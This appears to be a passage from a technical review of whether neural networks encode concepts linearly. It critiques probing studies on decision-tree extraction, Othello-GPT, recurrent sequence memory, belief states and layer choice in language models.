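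But the ranking does not test the τ-bounded condition. The implementation limited the length of the weight vector only indirectly, through short training. It set no maximum error, so the best 1,000 candidates survived even if their errors were large. Boix-Adserà does not report the errors or lengths of the winning probes. The results show only that true paths are easier to read than most false ones, not that their probes are short and accurate.

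A ranking can succeed even when no two-variable target function has an exact probe. One example uses the tree from the start of this section and a map that lists only a constant, the 100 inputs and the network's output. The output is correlated with x1 AND x2, so a probe can use it to approximate that function. The best probe has a mean squared error of 1/32, compared with 1/16 for an AND of two variables that the tree never combines. Only eight of the 19,800 two-variable ANDs have the lower error, and the tree's four two-variable paths are among them. A search that ranked all pairs would therefore find the right tree, although this map does not represent those four functions.

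Real activations also contain the output, at least approximately, because a linear map computes it from the penultimate layer. In deeper trees, each path accounts for less of the output, so this shortcut is probably weaker, and the results at depth 5 are better evidence for readable intermediate steps than those at depth 2.

The share of possible ANDs examined makes the probe search look more efficient than it is. A depth-5 tree checks at most 31 different variables, and flipping any variable that affects the output changes the output for at least 1/16 of uniform inputs. Flipping each of the 100 variables in turn on 200 random examples would almost certainly find all the variables that matter, using about 20,000 evaluations of the network. That would leave only 6 million ANDs of up to five variables, or 0.24% of the total. The probe search examined about one-eleventh as many, but this alternative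 doesn't use the activations and could score each AND by its correlation with the output, which takes much less computation than training a probe.

### Extending the method to graphs

Le and Weber apply the same approach to algorithms on graphs, which are sets of vertices joined by edges. Each vertex holds one bit. In every round, the same decision tree computes a new bit for each vertex from the current bits, the edges and the vertex's identity. The output is the last vertex's bit after a fixed number of rounds. The goal is to recover the decision tree from a neural network trained on the whole computation.

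Extracting one ordinary decision tree for the whole computation can be impractical. Le and Weber give the example of deciding whether a path of at most two edges joins the first and last of n vertices. A simple rule repeated for a few rounds solves this problem, but a single decision tree needs at least 1.5^(n−2) leaves, or about 280 million for 50 vertices. The tree needs so many because each leaf that outputs 0 covers few graphs. Such a leaf must establish that the direct edge is missing and that, for every other vertex, at least one of the two edges that would form a path through it is missing.

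Each path in the rule's tree still gives an AND, but the target function is now the whole algorithm's output when the rule is that AND alone. Le and Weber's theorem assumes that these functions have probes of length at most τ. For n vertices, l rounds and trees of depth r and size s, the stated running time is polynomial in quantities that include τ, B, m, s^n and 2^(nlr). Le and Weber describe the method as efficient only if n and l are fixed and the trees are shallow. Their experiments use six vertices, six rounds and trees of depth up to 5, so 2^(nlr) reaches 2^180.

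The proof of this running time also has a gap. The rule's tree starts by checking which vertex it is updating, but the output comes only from the last vertex. If an AND contains the checks for any other vertex, the algorithm outputs 0 for every input. The all-zero probe computes this function exactly, so the search doesn't separate true paths from false ones for those vertices and keeps them all. Le and Weber's lemma bounds the number of paths kept by assuming that each AND leads to a function with a particular non-zero term, but a function that is always 0 has no such term.

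### Accuracy of the extracted graph algorithms

Le and Weber trained 5-layer ResNets of width 1,000, using a separate random tree for each of the six vertices. Like Boix-Adserà, they kept the k lowest-error candidates during the search instead of applying a norm bound.

| Depth | Network's accuracy | Extracted model's accuracy, k = 10 | Extracted model's accuracy, k = 200 | Its agreement with the network, k = 200 |
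|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.652 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| 5 | 0.791 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.739 |

The extracted models are much worse than those in Boix-Adserà's experiments, and keeping more candidates barely helps. At depth 2 with k = 200, the extracted model was wrong on about a quarter of inputs even though the search probed every possible AND, so too narrow a search can't be the reason. The second phase may have missed the right tree, because it kept only about 200 of the 289 possible paths for most vertices and used random sampling to estimate how well each combination of trees matched the network. If the probes used the target functions from the theorem, functions that are always 0 could also have filled the list of best candidates.

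These results are therefore weak evidence that the method works on graphs. They don't show that the networks lack linear representations of the target functions, since the extraction could have failed for other reasons.

### What the norm-bounded probes measured

Le and Weber did apply a norm bound in a separate test, in which they probed only for the paths in the true trees. At depth 5, the test error was 0.060 without a bound and 0.218 with weight vectors limited to a norm of 0.001. They describe these errors as averages but do not say whether the error for each path is itself a mean over inputs.

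The errors with the bound at depths 2 and 3 are above 1, the most that the all-zero probe could have if these were mean squared errors. Even without the bound, the error at depth 3 was 0.330, while always predicting the target's average gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

If the errors were sums over the six vertices, dividing by six would bring all of them below these limits. But Le and Weber define each target as a single output bit, so there is no obvious reason to sum over vertices. We can't tell whether 0.218 is low unless we know what the errors add up.

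The ratio between the two errors would not change if both were sums over the same number of terms. But Le and Weber trained the unbounded probes with Adam and the bounded ones with projected gradient descent, which shortens the weight vector whenever it exceeds the limit. Some of the difference in error may therefore come from the optimiser.

The lower errors for deeper trees are not good evidence of better representations either. An AND of more variables equals 1 on fewer inputs, so the all-zero probe also has lower error on deeper trees. For ordinary ANDs on uniform inputs, its mean squared error, averaged over all paths in a complete tree, falls from 0.43 at depth 2 to 0.10 at depth 5. Repeating the rule over several rounds changes these numbers, but comparing depths would still require the all-zero probe as a baseline.

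### Is extraction easier than learning from examples?

Boix-Adserà contrasts extraction, which takes polynomial time, with learning a tree from random examples. The best known learning algorithm with a guarantee takes time that grows as d to a power on the order of log s and may return a much larger tree than necessary.

The comparison leaves out the data and computation needed to train the network. The network has already learned the function from up to a million examples, and the theorem assumes that training has produced short probes for every intermediate step. Boix-Adserà calls the approach "learn first, distill later" and acknowledges that the first stage takes most of the data and computation. The hardness results also concern the worst case, and the random trees in the experiments were not hard to learn, since ordinary training on uniform inputs learned them well enough for the search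 to recover most of them exactly.

A fairer baseline for extraction from activations is extraction from the network's outputs alone. For uniform inputs, Boix-Adserà cites an earlier output-only algorithm that runs in roughly d² · s^O(log log s) time. This is almost polynomial, so reading the activations gives only a modest improvement. For functions that depend on only k inputs, outputs alone already allow efficient extraction, in time that scales as a power of d that does not grow with k. The theoretical benefit is larger for arbitrary distributions, where finding a small tree from outputs alone is NP-hard, although the new algorithm then takes time exponential in the tree's depth.

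One of the hardness results that Boix-Adserà cites is no longer supported. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) reported that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees under arbitrary distributions if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, even algorithms that make random choices need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The lower bound applied even to algorithms given explicit descriptions of the function and the distribution, so it was also relevant to distillation, where the algorithm has the whole network.

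The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that runs in subexponential time, and OpenAI announced another in the same month. A deterministic algorithm also refutes the randomised version, because it counts as a randomised algorithm that makes no random choices. Koch and colleagues' lower bound may still be true, but it now needs a different proof.

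This has no immediate practical effect on extracting or learning trees. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The other hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is still NP-hard, and so is finding a small tree from a network's outputs under arbitrary distributions. The lower bound for algorithms that use only statistical averages over the examples needs no unproved assumption. Theorem 3.6 does not use the hypothesis either, and Le and Weber's lower bound for path-finding comes from counting graphs.

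## Controlled experiments: game boards, repeated sequences and hidden states

As with the decision trees, a researcher who trains a network on a board game, a copying task or an artificial random process knows which internal variables would solve the task. Three well-known experiments of this kind tested whether a network encodes those variables linearly. The result depended on the target function in the first, the size of the network in the second, and the number of layers in the representation map in the third.

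### A board that looked non-linear

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the state of the board, but working out that state requires tracking every colour change.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

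Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was non-linear "in an essential way".

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but changed the target. A disc now counted as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and as "yours" otherwise.

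| Probe | Target for each square | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Lee and colleagues report 62–75% for the first row, but the 62% appears to come from the input embedding, before the model has combined any moves. It is therefore fairer to compare 75% with 99.6%.

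### Why the recoding is not linear

Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The mine/yours value is then m = c·p. Since p² is always 1, it follows that

c = m·p.

This is XOR again, because the colour depends on whether m and p match. Even if a layer encodes m and p perfectly, the best linear probe for c gives m and p zero weight when "mine" and "yours" are equally common and each player is to move equally often.

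Such a probe can still separate discs from empty squares. About 47% of squares are empty in these games, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 47% + 53%/2 = 73.5%. That is close to the 75% in the table, although Li and colleagues' own linear probes reached almost 80%.

A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. For every combination of m and p,

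c = relu(m + p) + relu(−m − p) − 1,

and this also gives 0 for empty squares. Two hidden units per square are enough, so the success of the non-linear probe did not show that the model stored the board non-linearly.

Choosing different inputs would also have changed the result. On black's turns, "mine" always means black, so a linear probe fitted and tested only on those positions should classify squares by colour about as well as by "mine" and "yours". A linear probe for colour fails when the data include both players' turns.

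The two descriptions of the board contain the same information, provided the player to move is also known. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the same kind of recoding in a small logic circuit. They replace one of two binary variables with one that records whether the two match, and prove that such a reversible recoding keeps the effects of interventions consistent if the interventions are translated too. For Othello, mine and yours are arguably the more natural variables, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues admit that this was easier to see in hindsight.

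A high score on the right target also needs to be compared with a baseline, because some of the board is easy to guess. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) computed how accurately each square can be predicted from which player placed a disc there, ignoring all flips. This baseline was 80% accurate for black/white, higher than the 74% Garg reports for the linear probe. For mine/yours, the baseline was 81% accurate, and the linear probe's 99% closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The mine/yours probe therefore picks up the effects of flips. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the probe also succeeds on a single-layer Othello model, so this doesn't require a deep network.

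### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses the board it encodes, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their non-linear probe decoded a different colour for one square. They made the changes by gradient descent, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit in each later one. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves and missing legal moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

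Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition of a multiple of the probe vector at each layer.

| Edit | No intervention | Non-linear probe | Adding the linear probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The non-linear edits worked without showing that a linear description existed. On any given turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing it between "yours" and "mine", so the linear and non-linear edits may have pushed the activations in similar directions.

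The model probably uses more than the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, its predictions are sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. Editing the model's representation of the board still works late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model combines the board with simpler cues, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then.

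Another possibility is that the model keeps several copies of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the probe's directions from one layer and fitted a new linear probe to what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which suggests the layer has no second linear copy. But always answering "empty" should score about 47%, so either the score weights the three answers equally or the new probe was poorly fitted.

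### Storing a sequence at different scales

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden vector. To repeat a sequence, it must have stored the whole sequence in that vector by the time it has read the last token. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and each repeated 95% to 100% of sequences without error.

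Each unit has a gate z between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its old value a new value u replaces:

h_new = (1 − z)·h_old + z·u.

In the largest network, the gates of different units close sharply at different times, which leaves separate units for separate positions. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually together, so each token enters the vector at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version of this mechanism:

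h = e(first token) + 0.4·e(second) + 0.16·e(third) + …

The vector e(a) for a token a is the same at every position, so only its scale indicates where the token belongs in the sequence. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest scale. The scales of all later tokens add up to less than 0.67, so together they can't outweigh it. The network then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts that token's vector, which leaves the second token with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

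A two-token sequence is enough to show why a linear probe fails. The table gives the multiple of e(a) in the hidden vector.

| Is a first? | Is a second? | Multiple of e(a) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.4 |

To detect a in second place, a probe would have to accept 0.4 and 1.4 but reject 0 and 1, which no threshold can do. Giving weight to the other tokens' vectors doesn't help. Any weighted sum that ranks "b, a" above "a, b" must give b's vector more weight than a's, so it also ranks "b, b" above "a, a", even though only "a, a" has a in second place.

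Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under the definitions used here, it is a counterexample to linear readout but not to linear storage, because the simplified hidden vector is exactly a sum of concept vectors, in which "a is second" has the vector 0.4·e(a). This agrees with Zhang and McCoy's finding that token-position pairs combine by addition in networks that copy sequences. But this representation conflicts with Olah's requirement that a longer vector mean a more intense feature, since making 0.4·e(a) 2.5 times longer turns "a is second" into "a is first".

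### How Csordás and colleagues tested for onions

Csordás and colleagues compared three kinds of edit to the hidden vector of the trained networks:

- **Position.** They searched for a rotation of the vector after which each position had its own set of dimensions, and copied one position's values from another sequence.
- **Pairs.** They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens.
- **Onion.** They subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by a learned scale that depends on the position.

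An edit succeeded if the network then produced the intended sequence. The last row shows attempts to read the whole sequence at once with linear probes.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position edit | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Pair edit | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

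The onion edit also works on the largest networks, where positions have their own linear subspaces, so its success doesn't rule out linear encoding. The evidence for onion representations in the small networks is that the onion edit succeeds where the linear methods fail. A probe with a hidden layer decoded only 4% of sequences from the 64-unit networks, while a probe that removed tokens in order decoded 97%.

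The 1% accuracy for linear probes may understate how much they can decode. If a sequence counts as correct only when every token is right, a probe that decodes half the tokens correctly would get about 0.8% of seven-token sequences right.

A lack of space is only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. With 64 units, these networks still solved the task perfectly, and linear probes could decode 89% of their sequences. Whether a network's memory is linearly readable can therefore depend on whether it receives its own outputs, even when the network size and training sequences are the same.

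The pure onion may also be too simple for other networks. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tested the idea on representations of speech sounds. The scale shrank with position as predicted, but each sound's direction also rotated. A spiral described the data better than a pure onion, especially from the fourth position onwards. If directions rotate enough, linear probes may be able to separate positions that they would confuse in a pure onion.

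### Beliefs about a hidden process

A hidden Markov model produces tokens while moving at random between hidden states. An observer who knows the model but can't see the states can still calculate the probability of each state from the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief. After a token x, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = b·T(x) / (the sum of the entries of b·T(x)),

where b is the old belief and T(x) contains the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state.

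Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes, then used linear regression with a constant term to predict the belief from the activations. In the Mess3 process, which has three states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern in a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64 activations of the final layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

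Three controls support this result. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression could not recover the pattern and placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is an easy case for the final layer because the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a layer that supports good predictions must contain the belief in some form. That form need not be linear, since log-odds are linear in the final layer's activations while beliefs are linear in probabilities. But log-odds are nearly linear in probabilities when the probabilities vary over a narrow range.

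In other processes, distinct beliefs about the hidden state give the same probabilities for the next token. One example in the paper repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Before any token arrives, all three states are equally likely, and so are 0 and 1. After the tokens 1 and 0, the next token must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability, so the prediction is the same as at the start. But if that next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1, whereas a 0 at the very start is followed by 1 with probability 2/3.

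Shai and colleagues tested a network trained on a process that produces two random bits and then their XOR. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's hidden state, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Linear regression failed to recover these beliefs from the activations of any single layer, including the final one, but succeeded when all the layers were concatenated. The final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, and the earlier layers each represent part of the belief.

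Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This comparison adds less evidence than it seems to, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the true beliefs. The main evidence is the regression's low error. The shuffling and held-out tests described above used Mess3. Such tests matter even more when layers are concatenated, because the regression then has several times as many weights to fit.

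Good prediction does not require linearly readable beliefs. Shai and colleagues report that a hand-built transformer solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding in the trained networks is therefore a result of training.

### Which beliefs?

A network receives only tokens, and many different hidden Markov models can produce the same tokens with the same probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) argues that the target is still not arbitrary, because the smallest set of beliefs needed for prediction has a geometry that depends only on the process. The paper reports the same geometry in recurrent, feed-forward and hybrid networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention could build this geometry by moving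 information between positions.

The choice of target matters more when a process has several parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes and gave each combination of their outputs its own token, so the data contained no labels for the parts. The belief about each part's hidden state varies in two dimensions. Representing the five beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions, while giving a probability to every combination of states takes 242.

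Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained network's activations, and linear regression recovered the belief about each part from the activations. The dimensions for different parts were nearly orthogonal. This also held in a network with 480 activations per layer, which had room for all 242 dimensions. When noise linked the parts, so that the best predictions required more than separate beliefs, networks still began with about 10 dimensions and used more later in training. Recurrent networks gave similar but less clear results.

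The belief about each part is therefore linear in these activations, but the probability of a combination is a product, like an Othello disc's colour. Eleven dimensions cannot linearly represent 242 independent quantities. The remaining 5% of the variance might contain some of the products at a small scale. A probe would then need a weight vector with a large norm to read them, and the result would depend on τ.

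### How far small networks can stand in for large ones

Small networks are most useful for testing general claims. The experiments with small recurrent networks show that training can produce a memory that linear probes can't read. The Othello experiments show that a probe may fail because its target was poorly chosen. With small networks, researchers can also change one feature of the training at a time, such as whether a network receives its own outputs. They can rarely afford to do this with a large language model.

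These experiments don't show how common each kind of encoding is in large models. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and its data contain no errors and follow only one set of rules. It also has 512 activations for a board of 64 squares, so unlike a language model, it has little need to store more concepts than it has dimensions.

Csordás and colleagues found only onion representations in their smallest networks, while their larger ones had room for linear subspaces. But they point out that large language models also have few dimensions relative to the number of features they handle, so the pressure to compress could favor onion representations there too, though they did not test transformers.

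Beliefs raise a similar problem. An ideal observer of natural language would hold a belief with far more entries than a model has activations, so Shai and colleagues (2024) infer that a model could represent it only in compressed form. One such form would be a separate belief about each independent part of the process that generates text. For 100 parts with three states each, separate beliefs need 200 dimensions, while a probability for every combination of states needs about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Testing this on a language model would require knowing what the parts are.

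## Probing studies of pretrained language models, layer by layer

Researchers who probe pretrained language models have to choose a concept to look for, because nobody has a list of the variables a model needs to predict natural text. They collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, then record the model's activations at one layer and one token of each text. They fit a linear classifier to the activations from some of the texts and report its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy depends on several choices that readers can't infer from the number alone, starting with which texts count as lacking the concept.

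### Choosing the texts, tokens and weights

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a probe meant to detect politicians may instead detect anything political, including "The Democratic Party", if every text is a person's name. If the comparison texts are random words, the probe may detect people in general. Held-out accuracy can be high in both cases, because the same shortcut works on the held-out texts.

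The choice of token raises a similar problem. A concept such as "this text is in French" covers many tokens, so researchers often average the activations over all of them. A probe on the average may succeed even if the layer has only separate features for French nouns and French verbs.

Gurnee and colleagues also restricted the probe's weights, but they allowed at most k non-zero weights rather than limiting the length of the probe vector. A probe with k = 1 therefore reads a single unit. They probed for over 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to spread a concept over several units that also responded to unrelated things. Middle layers had units that seemed to be dedicated to one concept, such as Python code.

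Limiting the number of nonzero weights in a probe allows the same set of probes after individual units are rescaled, but not after the layer is rotated. The opposite is true of a bound on the norm of the weights. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied their limit to the units inside each block, where the activation function acts on each unit separately and so creates preferred coordinates that the residual stream lacks.

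### The same word vectors on two tests

Word vectors show how much the choice of data can matter. The 75% and 30% analogy scores for GloVe mentioned earlier came from separate evaluations, so differences in training could have contributed to the gap. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, ruled this out by running both tests on one set of GloVe vectors. Accuracy was 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on their own test, BATS.

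The Google test has few relations and gives them unequal weight. Two categories about countries and their capitals make up 57% of its semantic questions. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Gladkova and colleagues give scores by relation for vectors built directly from word counts, which found the same relations easy and hard as GloVe did:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
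| Country and capital | Greece, Athens | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0% |
| Noun and "-less" | life, lifeless | 0% |

So even the relation behind "king" and "queen", the standard illustration of linear structure, worked for only a quarter of the questions.

A low score on this analogy test is only weak evidence against linear encoding. To complete "cherry is to red as potato is to …", the method computes red − cherry + potato and picks the nearest of about 300,000 words. With the count-based vectors, it picked "potatoes" instead of "brown". A linear probe might still perfectly separate colour words from names of things using the same vectors.

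### Where probes do best

Activations in a transformer also vary with depth. Lee and colleagues collected results for many concepts in their survey, including these:

| Concept | Models | Where linear encoding is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Middle layers, with a decline afterwards |
| Location of places, release dates of books | LLaMA-2, Pythia | Levels off about halfway through |
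| Political perspective | LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Middle layers |
| Truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and others | A 28-layer model | Layer 15 |

Probe accuracy for location levels off halfway through the network, so the last layer is about as good as the middle ones. This shows only that the concept takes half the network to become readable. Only a decline, as for sentiment, shows that the last layer is worse. Several of the studies also measured steering, and the best layer for changing a concept may not be the best one for reading it.

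Hierarchies can also be read from intermediate layers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested facts such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and "Japan is part of Eastern Asia". They used linear maps to approximate how the model computes the larger category from the smaller one, with a separate map for each subject area and level of the hierarchy. They inverted each map to get a direction for each larger category. They then classified "Osaka" by choosing the category whose direction had the largest inner product with its activations.

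In Llama 3.1 8B, this method was right for 52% of research topics, 68% of locations, 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organisations. An ordinary linear probe fitted to the same activations scored between 36% and 72%, even though its training data included some of the test data. A low score from an ordinary probe can therefore mean that the fitting method missed a better direction. Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so these figures don't cover everything in the hierarchies.

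Some concepts become clearest late in the network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that use sparse autoencoder features to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool. In GPT-OSS, 13 of the 20 most important features came from layer 23, close to the end. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, so the layer with the best autoencoder features may not be the layer where a raw probe works best.

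### The final layer in theory and in practice

The theorems about word pairs and next-word probabilities apply only to the final layer, while probes often do best at layers well before it. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem. They add that most of the non-linear encodings in their survey came from the final layer.

The theory and the experiments are compatible because they usually concern different target functions. The theorems cover concepts that distinguish one possible next word from another. A sentiment probe tests for a property of the text so far, and the final layer at a given token only has to keep information that affects the next word. After "The film was terrible. I saw it on", the next word is likely to be a day of the week whatever the reviewer thought of the film. But whether to call a tool is a decision about what to write next, which may be why probes can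 detect it so late in the network.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how general the pattern is. They used each layer's output as a vector for a whole text and scored these vectors on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, an earlier layer beat the last one. The improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

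A small improvement over the last layer could come partly from picking the best of many earlier layers. Suppose all 32 layers of a model were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1 point. The best of the first 31 would beat the last by about 2 points on average. Errors on a shared test set are correlated, which makes this effect smaller, and the effect can't explain a gap of 16 points.

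Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers by compression. They take the inner products between all the token vectors in a text, arrange them in a matrix, and divide the matrix's eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p1, p2 and so on. The entropy is then

S = −(p1·log p1 + p2·log p2 + …).

The entropy of a layer's vectors is 0 if they all lie along one line, and log r if they spread evenly over r perpendicular directions. In Pythia, which predicts the next token from the previous ones, the entropy dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers have discarded noise but kept what matters about the text, while the last layer has become too specialised in predicting the next token.

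The second half of this explanation fits the difference in target functions, but the role of compression is less convincing. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, shows little compression, yet its last layer also performs worse than earlier ones. The image models BEiT and MAE learn similarly, by filling in missing parts of images, but their accuracy rises through the last layer. For an image model that predicts the next patch, accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as it does for Pythia.

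The entropy can also fall without any loss of information. For example, 100 mutually perpendicular token vectors of length 1 have an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6. By the formula above, making one of them 100 times longer lowers the entropy to 0.1, although the vectors are as easy to tell apart as before.

Even if the compression is real, it would not explain why the surviving concepts are linear. A layer with fewer effective dimensions has room for fewer linearly readable concepts. Clustering and ranking also depend on distances between vectors, which a linear probe can ignore. Lee and colleagues, too, consider linearity an open question.

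### Combining the layers

Instead of choosing a layer, a researcher can use all of them. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit a separate predictor at each layer and extract one or more directions from it. They then fit a second predictor to the readings along all these directions. If the second predictor is a linear regression and there is one direction c per layer, the result is

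β1·(c1·φ1(x)) + β2·(c2·φ2(x)) + … + a constant,

where φ1(x) is the activation vector at the first layer and β1 is that layer's weight. This is itself a linear probe on the map that concatenates all the layers. It remains one even if a non-linear method found the directions, as in several of the versions that Beaglehole and colleagues tested.

The table shows their accuracy at detecting hallucinations (made-up content) with Llama-3.1-8B, using linear regression at both stages.

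| Benchmark | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

The largest gain came on the general HaluEval test, for which Beaglehole and colleagues reused directions learned from the questions and answers. Combining layers may therefore help most when the test data differ from the data used to learn the directions. But because most texts in that test contain no hallucination, always answering "no" would score at least 67%, which makes both results less impressive than they look.

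On HaluEval-Wild, the best single layer outperformed the map with more layers. The larger map always contains a probe at least as good, but the researchers had only about 550 training examples for six categories, and fitting more layers to so few examples can make the result worse. The differences on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are also smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested the detection of harmful, toxic and untruthful text using three models on three benchmarks. Linear regression did better with combined layers than with a single layer in seven of the nine comparisons, and only slightly worse in the other two. The largest gain raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.669 to 0.825. A non-linear predictor on a single layer scored 0.850 in the same test, so one layer already contained the information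 that linear regression had failed to extract.

Using all layers usually made detection worse in Drechsel and Herbold's tests of average differences, but a second regression can give unhelpful layers a weight near zero.

### Controls for what the probe itself learns

A probe may succeed because it has memorised the answers for individual words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare each real task with a control task. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

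The control changed which layer looked best in ELMo, an early language model. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at labelling parts of speech, but probes on the second were much more selective. One likely reason is that the first layer is closer to the words themselves, which makes random labels easier to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* also found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy.

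A linear probe can still learn the control task if the layer gives each of N words its own dimension, as in the trivial embedding described earlier. Bounding the probe's norm well below √N would prevent it from memorising the task in that case.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later questioned what the control task measures, arguing that the task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

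In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model labelled parts of speech with about 94% accuracy and scored 74% on the random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random labels doesn't prove that the result comes entirely from the probe, because a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the random labels easy to learn.

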